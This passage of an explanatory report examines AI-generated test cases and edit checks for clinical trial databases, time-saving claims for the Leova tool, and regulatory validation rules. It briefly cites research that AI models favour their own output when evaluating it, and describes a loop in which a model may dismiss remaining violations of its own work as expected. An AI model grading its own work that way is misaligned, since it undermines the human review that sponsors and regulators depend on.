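| No lower age limit | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| First visit counts as day 1 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| No limit on late visits | Missed | Caught | Caught |
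| Total caught | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A test set that catches every planted fault can still miss faults that nobody thought to plant. For example, the boundary values in the last column could miss an error in which the programmer calculates age by subtracting only the years, because the result is still correct for a participant whose birthday has already passed that year. Planted faults are useful for comparing test sets, but the percentage caught is a poor estimate of how many real faults remain.

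### The test oracle problem

So far the tester has always known the right answer. The source of that answer is called the test oracle. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that an oracle can be hard to find because, for many systems, the only way to check an output is to do the system's work again.

The same paper describes a partial solution. If a tester makes a test item by altering a valid one in a known way, the tester knows what result to expect. For example, a tester who changes a valid participant's age from 40 to 56 expects the database to flag the new age, but this expectation is right only if the trial's upper age limit really is 55.

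Suppose a single AI model misreads the protocol's age range of "18 to 55" as "18 to 65". It writes a rule with an upper limit of 65, then derives the boundary tests 17, 18, 65 and 66 from the same misreading. The database accepts 18 and 65 and raises queries about 17 and 66, so every test passes. Adding a 60-year-old to the test set would not help, because the model would mark that participant as acceptable too. Site staff who follow the protocol should still turn a 60-year-old away, but if they enrol one by mistake, the database will not raise a query.

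An omission is just as hard to detect. If the model misses the visit window, it writes neither the rule nor a test for it, so no test fails. Software that fills in forms also won't detect a confusing label, which a nurse trying out the database might notice.

Tests based on the finished build can also repeat its faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes older test generators such as EvoSuite, which record what a program does now and treat that as correct. Applied to the faulty database, such a tool would enter a 60-year-old participant, record that the database accepts the entry, and write a test requiring it to do so. That test can detect later changes, but it cannot find a fault that is already there.

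### How often AI-written tests repeat a mistake

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured a similar tendency in language models in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write short Python programs and kept only those that gave wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests for the faulty programs. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the program, and 25% when it started afresh with only the task description.

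Showing a model both the description and the faulty program lowered fault detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. When a model could see the program, also giving it the description made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the program first or check their own tests did not fix the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to check its work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults.

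In most conditions the tests ran more than 95% of the lines in the programs, so the usual measures of thorough testing did not reveal the problem either. A trial database could look equally well tested if a report counted only the edit checks that the synthetic participants triggered.

Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the least obvious fault for each task. The models were also small or fairly old, and stronger ones may make fewer mistakes. The gap between the two conditions is more useful than either rate, and it appeared in all five models.

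Models seem to be much better at inventing inputs than at predicting the right response. *Nexus* (2025) analyzes incorrect tests written by GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, for seven sets of programming tasks. In six sets, 80 to 91% of the errors were in the expected output, and the rest were in the input. The seventh had no input errors. A model like this could be trusted to suggest a participant who turns 56 between visits, but someone should check the database response it predicts.

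Wrong expectations also cause false alarms. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) examined samples of tests from GPT-4o and an older model, StarCoder. Some of StarCoder's tests failed on correct code, partly because the model added comparisons the test did not call for. In a trial, each such failure would send a programmer looking for a fault that does not exist.

### A correct specification

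The most obvious remedy is to give the test writer a reliable statement of what the database should do. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested how much this helps in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. One Claude model wrote small functions from brief requests that left room for mistakes with unusual inputs. Another wrote tests, and the first model then tried to correct the failures. Some test writers received a full specification, while the others received only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases.

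The final code was correct 38 percentage points more often with the specification, although both groups wrote the same number of tests. False alarms on correct code fell from 33% to zero. The researchers then looked for the cause. A test writer that planned its cases carefully but had no specification caught 2 of 30 bugs. It caught 27 with the specification as an ordinary paragraph and all 30 with one test for each rule. Doubling the number of tests written without a specification barely helped.

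This suggests that more synthetic participants are a poor substitute for a precise protocol when testing a trial database. However, the specifications in the experiment were correct because the researchers wrote them along with the tasks. They also wrote the reference tests used to check whether the final code worked. If a trial database's specification wrongly gave the upper age limit as 65, tests based on it would repeat the error. The tests therefore need to come from the protocol itself, or from a specification that somebody has compared with it.

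Even a vague description may be a better basis for tests than the code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with deliberately weakened task descriptions, and tests based on those still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with access to the code.

### Human review and a second reading

People can compare the rules and tests with the protocol, but they often approve things that are wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both cases, at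 around 4 out of 5.

Explanations in plain language did not improve their judgement overall. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. This is a warning for any system that shows a data manager a rule and a fluent explanation of why it is right.

A data manager's task is easier in one respect, because comparing "18 to 65" with a protocol's "18 to 55" takes no programming, as long as the two appear side by side. But a data manager may have hundreds of rules to compare, and participants in a pilot for the experiment began to lose attention after ten items. Reviewers would probably do better if they wrote down the expected response to a sample of records before seeing the AI's answer.

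In European railway signalling, the engineering company CLEARSY already has every data validation rule reviewed by an engineer other than the one who designed it, according to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026). The paper extends this requirement to rules that a language model writes.

A stronger check is to have a second person or model read the protocol and derive the rules without seeing the first version. Any difference between the two sets needs an explanation. Suppose each reader misreads 2% of the rules, or six in a database with 300. If the mistakes were unrelated, both readers would misread any given rule 0.04% of the time, which is about one shared mistake in every eight such databases.

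Two readers' mistakes are rarely unrelated, because a confusing sentence can mislead everyone who reads it. If the second reader also made a quarter of the first reader's mistakes, in the same way, one or two wrong rules would survive in every database. Shared mistakes are more likely when both readers are copies of one AI model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites a system in which a separate AI agent writes the tests, but also research showing that models favour their own output when they evaluate it. A person, or at least a different model, is a better second reader. Neither can settle what an ambiguous protocol means, so that question has to go back to the sponsor.

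### The Munich system

*Closing the Loop* (Belligoli, Weberpals and Flores Lopez, 2026) describes a system, designed by a team at the Technical University of Munich, that takes its test oracle from outside the AI model. The system applies synthetic data to a later stage than edit checks, the conversion of trial data to CDISC's SDTM tables. This conversion requires a mapping that specifies which field on the case report form supplies each column. Teams normally discover mistakes in the mapping only after they have produced the tables, but the Munich system is meant to find them before any real data exists.

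It works in a loop of five steps:

1. A program extracts every field from the case report form and from other sources, such as laboratory files.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, drafts the mapping with the relevant parts of the SDTM guide in front of it.
3. A generator creates synthetic tables from the draft, including boundary values, gaps in optional fields and terms with irregular capital letters.
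4. CDISC's Open Rules Engine (CORE), a free program, checks the tables against published rules.
5. The violations go back to the model, which must diagnose the cause and propose the smallest change that would correct it.

One wrong test code can break several rules, so the system groups violations by their probable cause before returning them. If the model repeatedly fails to correct a problem, the system sets it aside for a human expert.

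CORE's rules come from CDISC, so a mistake by Gemini does not change the rules used to check its work. CORE can catch a haemoglobin result in the wrong unit or a study day that does not fit its dates. But a mapping can satisfy every rule about format and still take a value from the wrong field. According to the paper, if the model leaves out a variable, the synthetic tables leave it out too, and the rules for that variable never run.

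Another weak point is that the loop can stop when the model classifies the remaining violations as expected and needing only documentation. Some violations are harmless, but the model is again judging its own work, so a person should approve that decision.

Belligoli and colleagues describe a design but report no measured results. They expect each round to take minutes and leave the evaluation across different trials for later. Planting wrong mappings and counting how many the loop corrects would be a good first test.

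### Other published systems

*Generating Synthetic Clinical Trial Data with AI* (Ma, Yang and Ma, 2025) describes a method for creating realistic trial data from Everest Clinical Research, a contract research organisation. The team exports a list of fields from the EDC system and adds instructions for each one, such as keeping age between 18 and 80. GPT-4o mini then generates records in batches of ten. A separate file fixes participant numbers and visit dates so that they match across forms.

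The records can go into an EDC system for testing or training, or help programmers prepare the analysis before real data arrives. However, the instructions require plausible values that obey the rules. If a participant's race is "other", for example, the model must also fill in the details box. To test whether the database raises a query when that box is empty, the team would also have to request records that break the rules.

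Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, tested PROVE, a system that looks for mistakes in the tables and figures of a trial's final report. They simulated a lung cancer trial ten times. Each simulation had a clean set of results and a copy with 15 planted errors, such as a percentage that did not match its count.

PROVE does the arithmetic with fixed code and can use a language model to identify what each row of a table means. When the row labels matched the wording the code was written for, every version of PROVE found all the errors, with or without a language model. When the researchers reworded the labels, the best version without a language model found 59% of the errors on average. With GPT-5.2 matching the labels, PROVE found 149 of 150 errors (99.3%).

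Seven biostatisticians who reviewed the same kind of material without AI found fewer errors, and their results varied more. They had to spend at least 15 minutes and were encouraged to continue for up to an hour, so this was a test of hurried checking. The researchers also planted only the types of error that PROVE's rules cover, so the 99.3% is weak evidence about other types. The division of labour is still sensible for database testing too.

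### How accurately AI writes data checks

Published measurements of AI-written edit checks for EDC systems are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from health records. In *Medical Data Pecking* (2025), Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues had GPT-4o write tests of whether a set of records was suitable for research on a particular disease. One test checked whether 55 to 70% of people with type 2 diabetes had fatty liver disease. The model searched for published figures, reviewed them in a second pass and turned them into code.

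It wrote 55 to 73 tests for each of four patient groups, but only 43 to 61% of the tests had an accurate expected value. In the diabetes group, 20 of the 54 failed tests relied on a figure that was wrong, imprecise or irrelevant, so a researcher who treated every failure as a defect in the data would have been misled more than a third of the time.

GPT-4o is an old model, and finding the correct rate of a disease is harder than copying an age limit from a protocol. The result is more relevant to limits that a protocol leaves out, such as the range of blood pressures a database should accept without a query, because an AI system has to find or estimate those limits, much as GPT-4o did with disease rates.

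Rules can also be filtered after a model has written them. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and Hütter, 2026) describes LeDQER, a system that shows a language model a faulty record and asks for rules that would catch the error. Four filters then remove rules that do not run, are incorrect, apply too narrowly or duplicate another rule. Software can easily check whether a rule runs or duplicates another. In a clinical trial, the correctness filter would need an independent reading of the protocol, because the protocol determines whether, for example, an upper age limit of 65 is correct.

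## How much time does Leova save?

BioInformatiCo said in an October statement that, with Leova, specialists tested and validated the database for one study in one day instead of five, a saving of four days, or 80%. The company is the only source for this figure, and *South Africa’s Leova Uses AI to Test Clinical Trial Databases* says broader evidence would be needed to establish how consistently the saving can recur in other studies.

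Neither that article nor Gibson identifies the study or gives its size, its number of edit checks or the number of faults each method found. It is also unclear how the company arrived at the five days. Its staff may have tested the same database twice, once by hand and once with Leova, which would be the best evidence. They may instead have compared the time taken with Leova to that of an earlier study, or estimated how long manual testing would have taken.

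The number of edit checks would show how thorough the testing could have been. Vikas Gulati of the drug company Vertex told the EDC supplier Veeva (2019) that his company generally programs 300 to 500 edit checks per study. With 300 checks and five test entries for each, a tester working five eight-hour days would have 96 seconds per entry, including the time to record the result. With 500 checks, it would be 58 seconds. That is very fast for anyone who also has to save a screen print each time, so the study may have been small or the manual testing fairly light.

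One eight-hour day with Leova allows 96 seconds for each of 300 checks. A data manager could look through the test results in that time, but could hardly compare every rule with the protocol. The company may have counted that comparison as part of the build instead of the testing, in which case the one-day figure leaves out some of the work.

The missing fault counts are a bigger problem, because if the faster method missed a fault that manual testing would have found, repairing the live database could easily take longer than the four days saved.

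### Four days out of a whole build

Collie says in the October statement that building and validating a trial database can take 10 to 20 weeks of specialist work. At five working days a week, that is 50 to 100 days:

| | 10-week build | 20-week build |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 50 days | 100 days |
| Testing by hand (5 days) | 10% of the total | 5% of the total |
| Saving with Leova (4 days) | 8% of the total | 4% of the total |

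On these figures, Leova's faster testing removes 4 to 8% of the work.

This calculation assumes that both figures describe comparable studies, that the 10 to 20 weeks include testing, and that one specialist works five full days a week. If the tested study was small and took only five weeks to build, four days would be 16% of the work. If two specialists worked full time for the whole 10 to 20 weeks, the share would fall to 2–4%.

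The saving could be larger over the life of a trial, because the team has to test the database again whenever it changes. An update takes about half as long as the original release, according to CenterWatch's report on the 2020 survey by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. If testing an update also took half as long, and Leova saved the same 80%, each update would save two days. A trial averages eight updates, according to ACRP, so the updates would save 16 days in total, four times the saving on the original build. It is unknown whether Leova performs as well on updates.

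### Industry figures for build times

The Tufts centre also has the best independent figures for whole builds. In 2017 it surveyed 257 companies, including 59 contract research organisations. They took an average of 68 days to build the database for a phase II or III trial, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Surmounting eClinical Data Volume and Diversity* (2018). The average in the 2020 survey was 69 days, compared with the 68.3 that CenterWatch gives for 2017, so builds had not become faster in three years.

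Applied Clinical Trials describes 68 days as "nearly 14 business weeks", which treats them as working days. If they were calendar days, the average would be just under 10 weeks. The same article cites Medidata figures, mostly for large drug companies, of 14 weeks for simple trials, 17 for moderately complex ones and 19 for the most complex. BioInformatiCo's range of 10 to 20 weeks is therefore reasonable for the industry.

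BioInformatiCo's own builds may be quicker. Contract research organisations in the 2017 survey built databases 20 days faster, and in 2020 organisations running fewer than 50 trials a year were faster in the early stages of data management. If BioInformatiCo's usual build is near the bottom of its range, four days is closer to 8% of the work than 4%.

Build times also vary widely. In 2017 the standard deviation, a measure of how far companies differ from the average, was over 61 days, more than 90% of the average. If BioInformatiCo compared its Leova study with a different study it had tested by hand, much of the difference could have come from the studies rather than from Leova.

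These surveys measured how long a build took, and their headline figures do not show testing hours separately. Many sponsors could not supply those hours anyway. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership that works on trial methods, held a meeting on AI in data management in May 2025. The meeting summary, *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #4* (2025), says sponsors often do not track how long they take to build the case report form, which makes the benefit of AI hard to measure.

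### Savings from drafting forms and rules

Leova also drafts the forms and edit checks, which could save more time than its testing does. If testing takes five days of a 50- to 100-day build, everything else takes 45 to 95 days. Cutting that by a tenth would save 4.5 to 9.5 days. BioInformatiCo's October statement gives no figure for drafting.

Other companies do publish figures for faster builds, though all of them are selling a product or service. Such figures appear in *Electronic Data Capture Recommender*, a May 2026 fact sheet from the contract research organisation IQVIA, and in material from two suppliers of EDC systems, Medidata's *Build Your Next Study in Days — Not Months — with AI* and Castor's *Accelerating the clinical trial lifecycle, from study build to database lock*.

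| Company | Usual build | Build with its AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
| IQVIA | Not given | 4 weeks, or 8 weeks with one round of sponsor testing |
| Medidata | 10 to 12 weeks | "Days" |
| Castor | 12 to 16 weeks | Under 4 weeks |

IQVIA's software reads a digital protocol and assembles a draft database from a library of standard forms and past studies. The company says this cuts initial design time by up to 62%. That figure is a best case, and the initial design is only one part of a build. If the initial design took 20 days of a 50-day build, a 62% cut would save about 12 days, three times what Leova saved on testing.

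The four-week version is faster partly because it skips a safeguard, the sponsor's own acceptance testing, and limits the sponsor to IQVIA's standards. A sponsor that wants to test the database or use its own approved standards gets the eight-week version.

Zelta, another EDC supplier, has the most ambitious target and talks of building and validating a study in 24 hours. Zelta's Mark Laney calls this a "North Star", or a direction to work towards, in an account of a webinar on Clinical Trials Arena. Complex studies on a new platform, or in an unfamiliar area of medicine, may take longer. Chris Walker of Alimentiv, a contract research organisation, said teams still have to consult clients and make study-specific decisions, however fast the individual tasks become.

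Some trial databases have been built quickly without AI. For ComFluCOV, the British vaccine trial whose database accepted duplicate participant numbers, two database managers and a trial manager built the participant database within three weeks, according to *Delivering COVID-19 vaccine trials at speed*. They adapted specifications from other Covid-19 vaccine trials and collected as little data as possible. Reuse can shorten testing too. Gulati said Vertex would no longer need to repeat acceptance testing on standard parts that had not changed since the previous study, because software could list the differences. A fair test of Leova would compare it with a manual team that already uses these methods.

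A broader survey suggests smaller savings than the suppliers advertise. *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* (Getz, 2025) summarises responses that the Tufts centre collected between May and August 2024 from 302 people at 79 sponsors and contract research organisations. Across 36 examples of AI in drug development, AI reduced the time taken by an average of 18%, including the extra time people spent reviewing the output. The average reduction for planning and design tasks was 13%.

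These are companies' own estimates, and AI has improved a lot since 2024. Even so, Leova's 80% exceeds the largest average saving that Getz mentions, 75% for patient monitoring. A saving that large is much easier to achieve in one study than as an average, and a company announcing an award has a strong incentive to choose its best example.

### Effort, calendar time and enrolment

BioInformatiCo measured its saving in days of specialist effort, not calendar days. If two people share five days of testing equally, they finish in two and a half days. If one person instead does the same testing in one day with Leova, the company saves four days of effort, but the database is ready only a day and a half sooner.

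*Integrating technology into complex intervention trial processes* (Drew, Poile and colleagues, 2016) describes a British trial of physical activity for people with Huntington's disease. The trial recruited 46 participants, but its custom-built system also assigned treatments and stored audio recordings. The team estimated that building and testing the system took 12 weeks of a data manager's time and about 10 weeks of a developer's. The two worked at the same time, so the work took roughly 12 weeks overall. Saving four days of the developer's time might not have finished it any sooner, because the data manager had more to do.

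In the same trial, the data manager's work cost about £9,134, or around £150 a day, so four days would have cost about £600. A commercial firm in 2026 would charge considerably more, but four days' work would still cost little compared with running a trial. Companies in the Tufts survey spent an average of $1.1 million to introduce each AI-enabled activity. A company would need a great many four-day savings to recover that amount.

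The contract determines who keeps the money saved. If a sponsor pays BioInformatiCo by the hour, faster testing should reduce the bill. If it pays a fixed price, BioInformatiCo keeps the saving unless it lowers the price. CTTI warns that contract research organisations whose business relies on manual labour may have little incentive to automate. For a small company with few specialists, the main benefit may be starting the next trial four days earlier.

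A shorter build brings enrolment forward only when the database is what is delaying it. Suppose the database will be ready in week 12. If the ethics committee will not approve the trial until week 14, finishing the database four days early will not bring enrolment forward. If approval comes in week 10, those four days could let the sites start enrolling sooner.

In the 2017 Tufts survey, 85% of sponsors and contract research organisations reported releasing the final database after the trial had begun. Respondents most often attributed slow builds to protocol changes, which 45% cited. Far fewer cited user acceptance testing. Faster testing won't prevent protocol changes, but it should reduce the work each one creates.

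Releasing a database early may still save time at the end of a trial. Companies that always released the database after enrolment began took an average of 54 days to lock it after the last participant's last visit, compared with 31 days for companies that never did. Late release may cause some of that delay, for example by leaving a backlog of data to enter. But a badly organised company would probably be slow both to release a database and to lock it, so the survey cannot show that finishing a build earlier would save those 23 days.

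Larger claims about AI in trials usually concern other tasks. In August 2026 the Tufts centre published a model of the time saved by an AI agent from the software company Medable that helps monitor cancer trials. The model combined industry benchmarks with Medable's own data. PharmaVoice reports a saving of about 18 weeks, partly from faster enrolment and earlier database lock, while Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) gives about 10 weeks. Neither figure shows how quickly a team can build or test a database.

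### A comparison that would settle the size of the saving

Time savings from AI are often poorly measured. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) reviewed companies' claims that AI saved 40 to 97% of the time in regulatory writing. Every figure came from a company that used or sold the tool, and none came from a side-by-side test of the old and new methods. BioInformatiCo's result also comes from the company itself, which has not described a side-by-side test.

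In a better-designed test in Baser's review, the fastest method also found the fewest relevant items, so time savings alone are not enough to judge a method. The test compared three ways of working through 234 publications for a review of medical evidence. AI alone saved 81% of the time but found only 48% of the relevant items. AI with human review saved 51% of the time and found 81% of the items, while people without AI found 89%. This task is quite different from testing a database.

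For Leova, a convincing comparison could use six recent databases, ranging from about 100 edit checks to 500:

1. Someone outside BioInformatiCo plants 20 known faults in a copy of each database and keeps the list secret.
2. One team tests databases 1 to 3 by hand and databases 4 to 6 with Leova.
3. A second team of similar experience does the reverse, so that both methods cover every database but no team tests the same one twice.
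4. Both teams record all their hours, including preparing the tests, reviewing the AI's output, investigating false alarms and writing up the evidence.
5. The organisers publish the hours, the faults found and the false alarms for each database.

Some of the planted faults should be misreadings of the protocol, such as an upper age limit of 65 instead of 55, in the study model that Leova uses to derive its tests. Leova's tests would miss these faults, so only the specialists could catch them, and the result would show how much their review contributes.

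How much time Leova saves could depend mainly on how long people spend reviewing its output. *AI in Clinical Development* (DCRI, 2026), which summarises an expert meeting at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, concludes that people cannot feasibly review every AI output at scale, and suggests concentrating on the riskiest. For a trial database, that could mean checking every rule on safety and the main outcomes against the protocol, and only a sample of the rest. If this review took two days instead of one, Leova would still save three of the original five days.

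## What do regulators require of a trial database built and tested with AI?

Regulators require a sponsor to validate a trial database before sites use it, whether people or AI built it. Validation means establishing and documenting that a system consistently does what its requirements specify. ICH defines it as lasting from the system's design until the sponsor retires it, so it also covers every later change to the database.

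Documenting the tests is as important as running them, because without records an inspector could not tell a tested database from an untested one. In its notice to sponsors, EMA calls it a concern that some sponsors could not give inspectors adequate evidence that their data collection software had been validated.

### The main rules

21 CFR Part 11, a binding US regulation published in 1997, is the oldest of the main texts. It covers electronic records that companies keep under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules or submit to the agency. The current wording is in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) on eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Part 11 requires validation to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. It gives no instructions for testing an individual trial's forms and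 does not mention AI.

The international guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), is more specific. ICH wrote it for medicine and vaccine trials whose results a company intends to submit to regulators. Its main part took effect in the European Union in July 2025. EMA's guideline on computerised systems, in force since September 2023, has the most detail on building and testing.

These texts affect a company in Johannesburg because its clients may want to use African trial data to seek approval in the United States or Europe. A trial run in South Africa must also satisfy the national regulator, SAHPRA, and a sponsor would need to check SAHPRA's expectations for AI separately.

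### The EDC product and the trial's build

A supplier's tests of its EDC system cannot show whether a particular trial's age limit is set correctly, so EMA expects separate documentation for the system and for its configuration in each trial. ICH also says validation should cover both standard functions and "protocol-specific configurations and customisations, including automated data entry checks and calculations".

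A sponsor may rely on the supplier's validation documents for the product, but only after examining them. EMA wants qualified staff to spend enough time on this examination and to review a suitable number of key requirements with their test cases. Inspectors can ask for the report of the examination, even if it is part of an audit report the sponsor would normally keep private.

EMA expects the team building the database to specify its configuration in advance, document it in detail and verify that it matches the protocol. The team must also validate the edit checks and document how it implemented each one. A certificate for the EDC product does not cover any of these steps.

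BioInformatiCo says it validates each trial's configuration as well as the software. It also trains staff in Part 11 and in categories 4 and 5 of GAMP 5, an industry guide to validating computerised systems. Category 4 is software that users configure, such as an EDC system, and category 5 is custom software, which presumably includes Leova.

The amount of testing can vary with the risk. ICH singles out functions such as assigning treatments, calculating doses and collecting the trial's main outcomes. An edit check on the main outcome therefore deserves more testing than one on a participant's occupation.

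Part 11 and ICH's section on validation do not explicitly require user acceptance testing. EMA says only that "it is recommended to involve users in the testing activities." A sponsor that let software do all the testing would not automatically break these rules, but it would have to explain to a European inspector why it had ignored EMA's recommendation. *Best Practice Recommendations* is firmer and tells sponsors to run acceptance tests themselves, at least for electronic questionnaires.

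A database can go live with known faults, but EMA requires the team to correct or mitigate any failure of a critical requirement first. The sponsor can accept a smaller fault, such as a misaligned label, if it assesses the fault and records the decision in the validation report. The sponsor then approves the report and signs off the release.

### Audit trails and signatures

Part 11 requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail and says that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." EMA wants the trail to cover each field rather than each page and, where applicable, to give the reason for a change. Ordinary users should not be able to switch it off. If an administrator can, the system should automatically log when they do.

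These rules mainly protect participants' data, but Part 11 also requires a history of changes to the system's documentation. If Leova drafts a specification and a data manager then edits it, the team should keep both versions in chronological order.

Under Part 11, an electronic signature must belong to one person and show the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, such as authorship, review or approval. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign. An AI system can draft a rule or run a test, but a person has to sign the approval.

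### Whether Leova itself needs validation

Rules on trial data may apply to Leova even though its test participants are invented. EMA's guideline covers systems that control processes that could affect the reliability of trial data, and it gives test management systems as an example. EMA also told a contract research organisation that the scope is not limited to systems handling participants' data, according to ICON's *Is the industry ready to comply with the new EMA guideline expectations* (2023).

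The more a team relies on Leova, the more evidence the sponsor should have that it works. If data managers compare every rule with the protocol and run some tests of their own, they have a second chance to catch Leova's mistakes. If they accept its list of passed tests, the sponsor needs good evidence that Leova detects faults. EMA accepts automated testing but expects each automated test case to contain the same key elements as a manual one.

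The EMA warns that some suppliers release new versions too quickly for sponsors to validate them. It says sponsors should not use new functions until they have validated them or assessed the supplier's evidence. A new AI model could interpret the same protocol differently than the previous one. Before using it on a live trial, BioInformatiCo could run it on protocols that people have already checked and compare the results.

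### Regulators' guidance on AI

EMA's definition of AI includes simple if-then rules, so an ordinary range check would count as AI. For now, its guideline applies the same general expectations to AI as to other systems and leaves any extra requirements to a possible future annex. ICH's E6(R3) has no separate section on AI.

The FDA published draft guidance on AI in January 2025. It sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible, starting with defining the question the model should answer and the context of its use. According to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance applies only to models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It was still a draft in early 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it since.

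Leova probably falls outside that scope, because it helps build a database and does not estimate a drug's effects. The boundary is not entirely clear, though. If Leova left out a check on the trial's main outcome and impossible values reached the analysis, the error could affect the evidence the FDA relies on. Part 11 would apply to the trial's records in either case.

More closely applicable guidance may be coming. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre updated its plans for the year in July to include guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre is not obliged to follow its list, and it does not seem to have published this guidance yet.

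Leadership changes at the FDA could cause delays. The commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). The acting commissioner said in July that AI was still a top priority. On a web page dated 16 November, the FDA (2026) also calls a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. Following an executive order, the page uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, so a sponsor looking for new guidance should search for both terms.

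The American and European regulators, FDA and EMA, have agreed on ten general principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life, which FDA (2026) announced in a January letter. Under these principles, companies should match their precautions to the risk, consider the whole life cycle and follow current AI standards, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. The principles are too broad to show a data manager how to test an edit check.

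The experts who met at Duke in January offered a more practical scale. According to DCRI, drafting documents is low risk, informing a trial's operations or analyses is intermediate, and directly affecting its outcomes or patients' decisions is high. Leova's work spans more than one level. Drafting a form is low risk if someone reviews it, but deciding that a check on the main outcome works is at least intermediate. The experts partly blamed companies' failure to separate these levels for excessive validation and long delays.

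### An inspector's questions about one rule

Suppose a protocol admits only people with a kidney function result of at least 60. An AI system writes a rule that flags lower results and tests it with 59 and 60. Midway through the trial, an amendment lowers the minimum to 45. The AI revises the rule and tests it with 44 and 45, and the database responds correctly to both.

A year later, an inspector finds a participant who enrolled on 3 March with a result of 52. The database raised no query, so the inspector asks why. These records should contain the answer:

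| Inspector's question | Record |
|---|---|
| What was the minimum? | Both versions of the protocol, with their approvals |
| Who set the limit in the database? | Each version of the specification, with its author, reviewer and approver |
| Did the rule work? | Approved test cases, expected and actual results, and the software version |
| Why did the rule change? | Change request citing the amendment, risk assessment and results of the new tests |
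| Who allowed the new version into use? | Validation report and signed release |
| When did this site start using it? | Release log and the site's approval for the amendment |
| Who entered 52, and when? | Audit trail |

ICH lists validation documents for trial-specific systems among a trial's essential records and says they should generally exist before the trial starts, so a team that waits until an inspection to assemble them would not meet that expectation.

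In this example, the site received approval for the amendment on 10 March but, according to the release log, had been using the new rule since 1 March. ICH says a site should receive an update only after all the approvals relevant to that site have been granted. The AI wrote the correct rule and sensible tests, but someone activated the rule nine days early. Testing with more synthetic participants would not have exposed the mistake, because the rule worked.

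The sponsor answers to the inspector, because ICH leaves it responsible for the "quality and integrity of the trial data" even when a contractor does the work. The person who signed the release has to explain why they signed it. The investigator, the doctor in charge at the site, would also have to explain why the site enrolled someone the approved protocol excluded.

If the sponsor judged this a serious breach, it would have seven days under EU law to tell the authorities. EMA therefore advises specifying in the contract which problems a contractor must report immediately. A contractor that spent two weeks investigating a suspected fault in its AI before telling anyone could make the sponsor miss the deadline.

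Part 11, E6(R3) and EMA's guideline do not specifically call for keeping the AI's unedited draft, but a careful team would keep it to show what the reviewers changed, along with the version of the AI and the protocol file it used. If the reviewers changed nothing in 300 rules, either the AI's draft was excellent or they did not read it closely.

### How well people catch AI's mistakes

One view is that human review makes automation acceptable. BioSpace's *How DIA Is Helping Regulators Turn AI Principles into Everyday Review Practice* (2026), an article paid for by DIA, a life science membership association, says regulators want a person involved in high-risk decisions but not where AI only saves administrative effort. The article is mostly about regulators' own use of AI, but the same reasoning suits a trial database. There is also some evidence that review helps, since AI with human review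 found far more of the relevant items than AI alone in the literature search test Baser described.

The opposing view is that people approve work because it looks finished. The programmers whom Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested did no better than chance at judging incorrect AI-written assertions. Even in Baser's example, people working without AI found more items than people reviewing the AI's output, though they also spent about twice as long, which may explain the difference. BioSpace reports that a DIA working group is developing a validation framework partly to prevent misplaced trust in only partially validated tools.

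Neither experiment involved trial databases, and each shows only how well people reviewed one kind of output. Still, they are a good reason to measure how well a review works instead of treating a signature as proof that it did. Signature times offer a rough check. A data manager who signs 300 rules individually in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each, too little time to compare it with the protocol. A single signature for the whole set would not show this.

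A better check is to plant wrong rules among those awaiting review, count how many the reviewer catches, and remove them all before release. Twenty would be a start, but a perfect score would not prove much. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

To show with the same confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of errors, the team would need to plant 59 errors and the reviewer would need to catch them all. One small database can't hold that many planted errors, but a company could combine results from several trials.

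DCRI's experts also suggest using a second AI system to check the first and pass doubtful cases to a person. They caution that adding a second system can make the setup more complex and fragile, and that such checking systems themselves need research. A sponsor would have to validate the second system as well.
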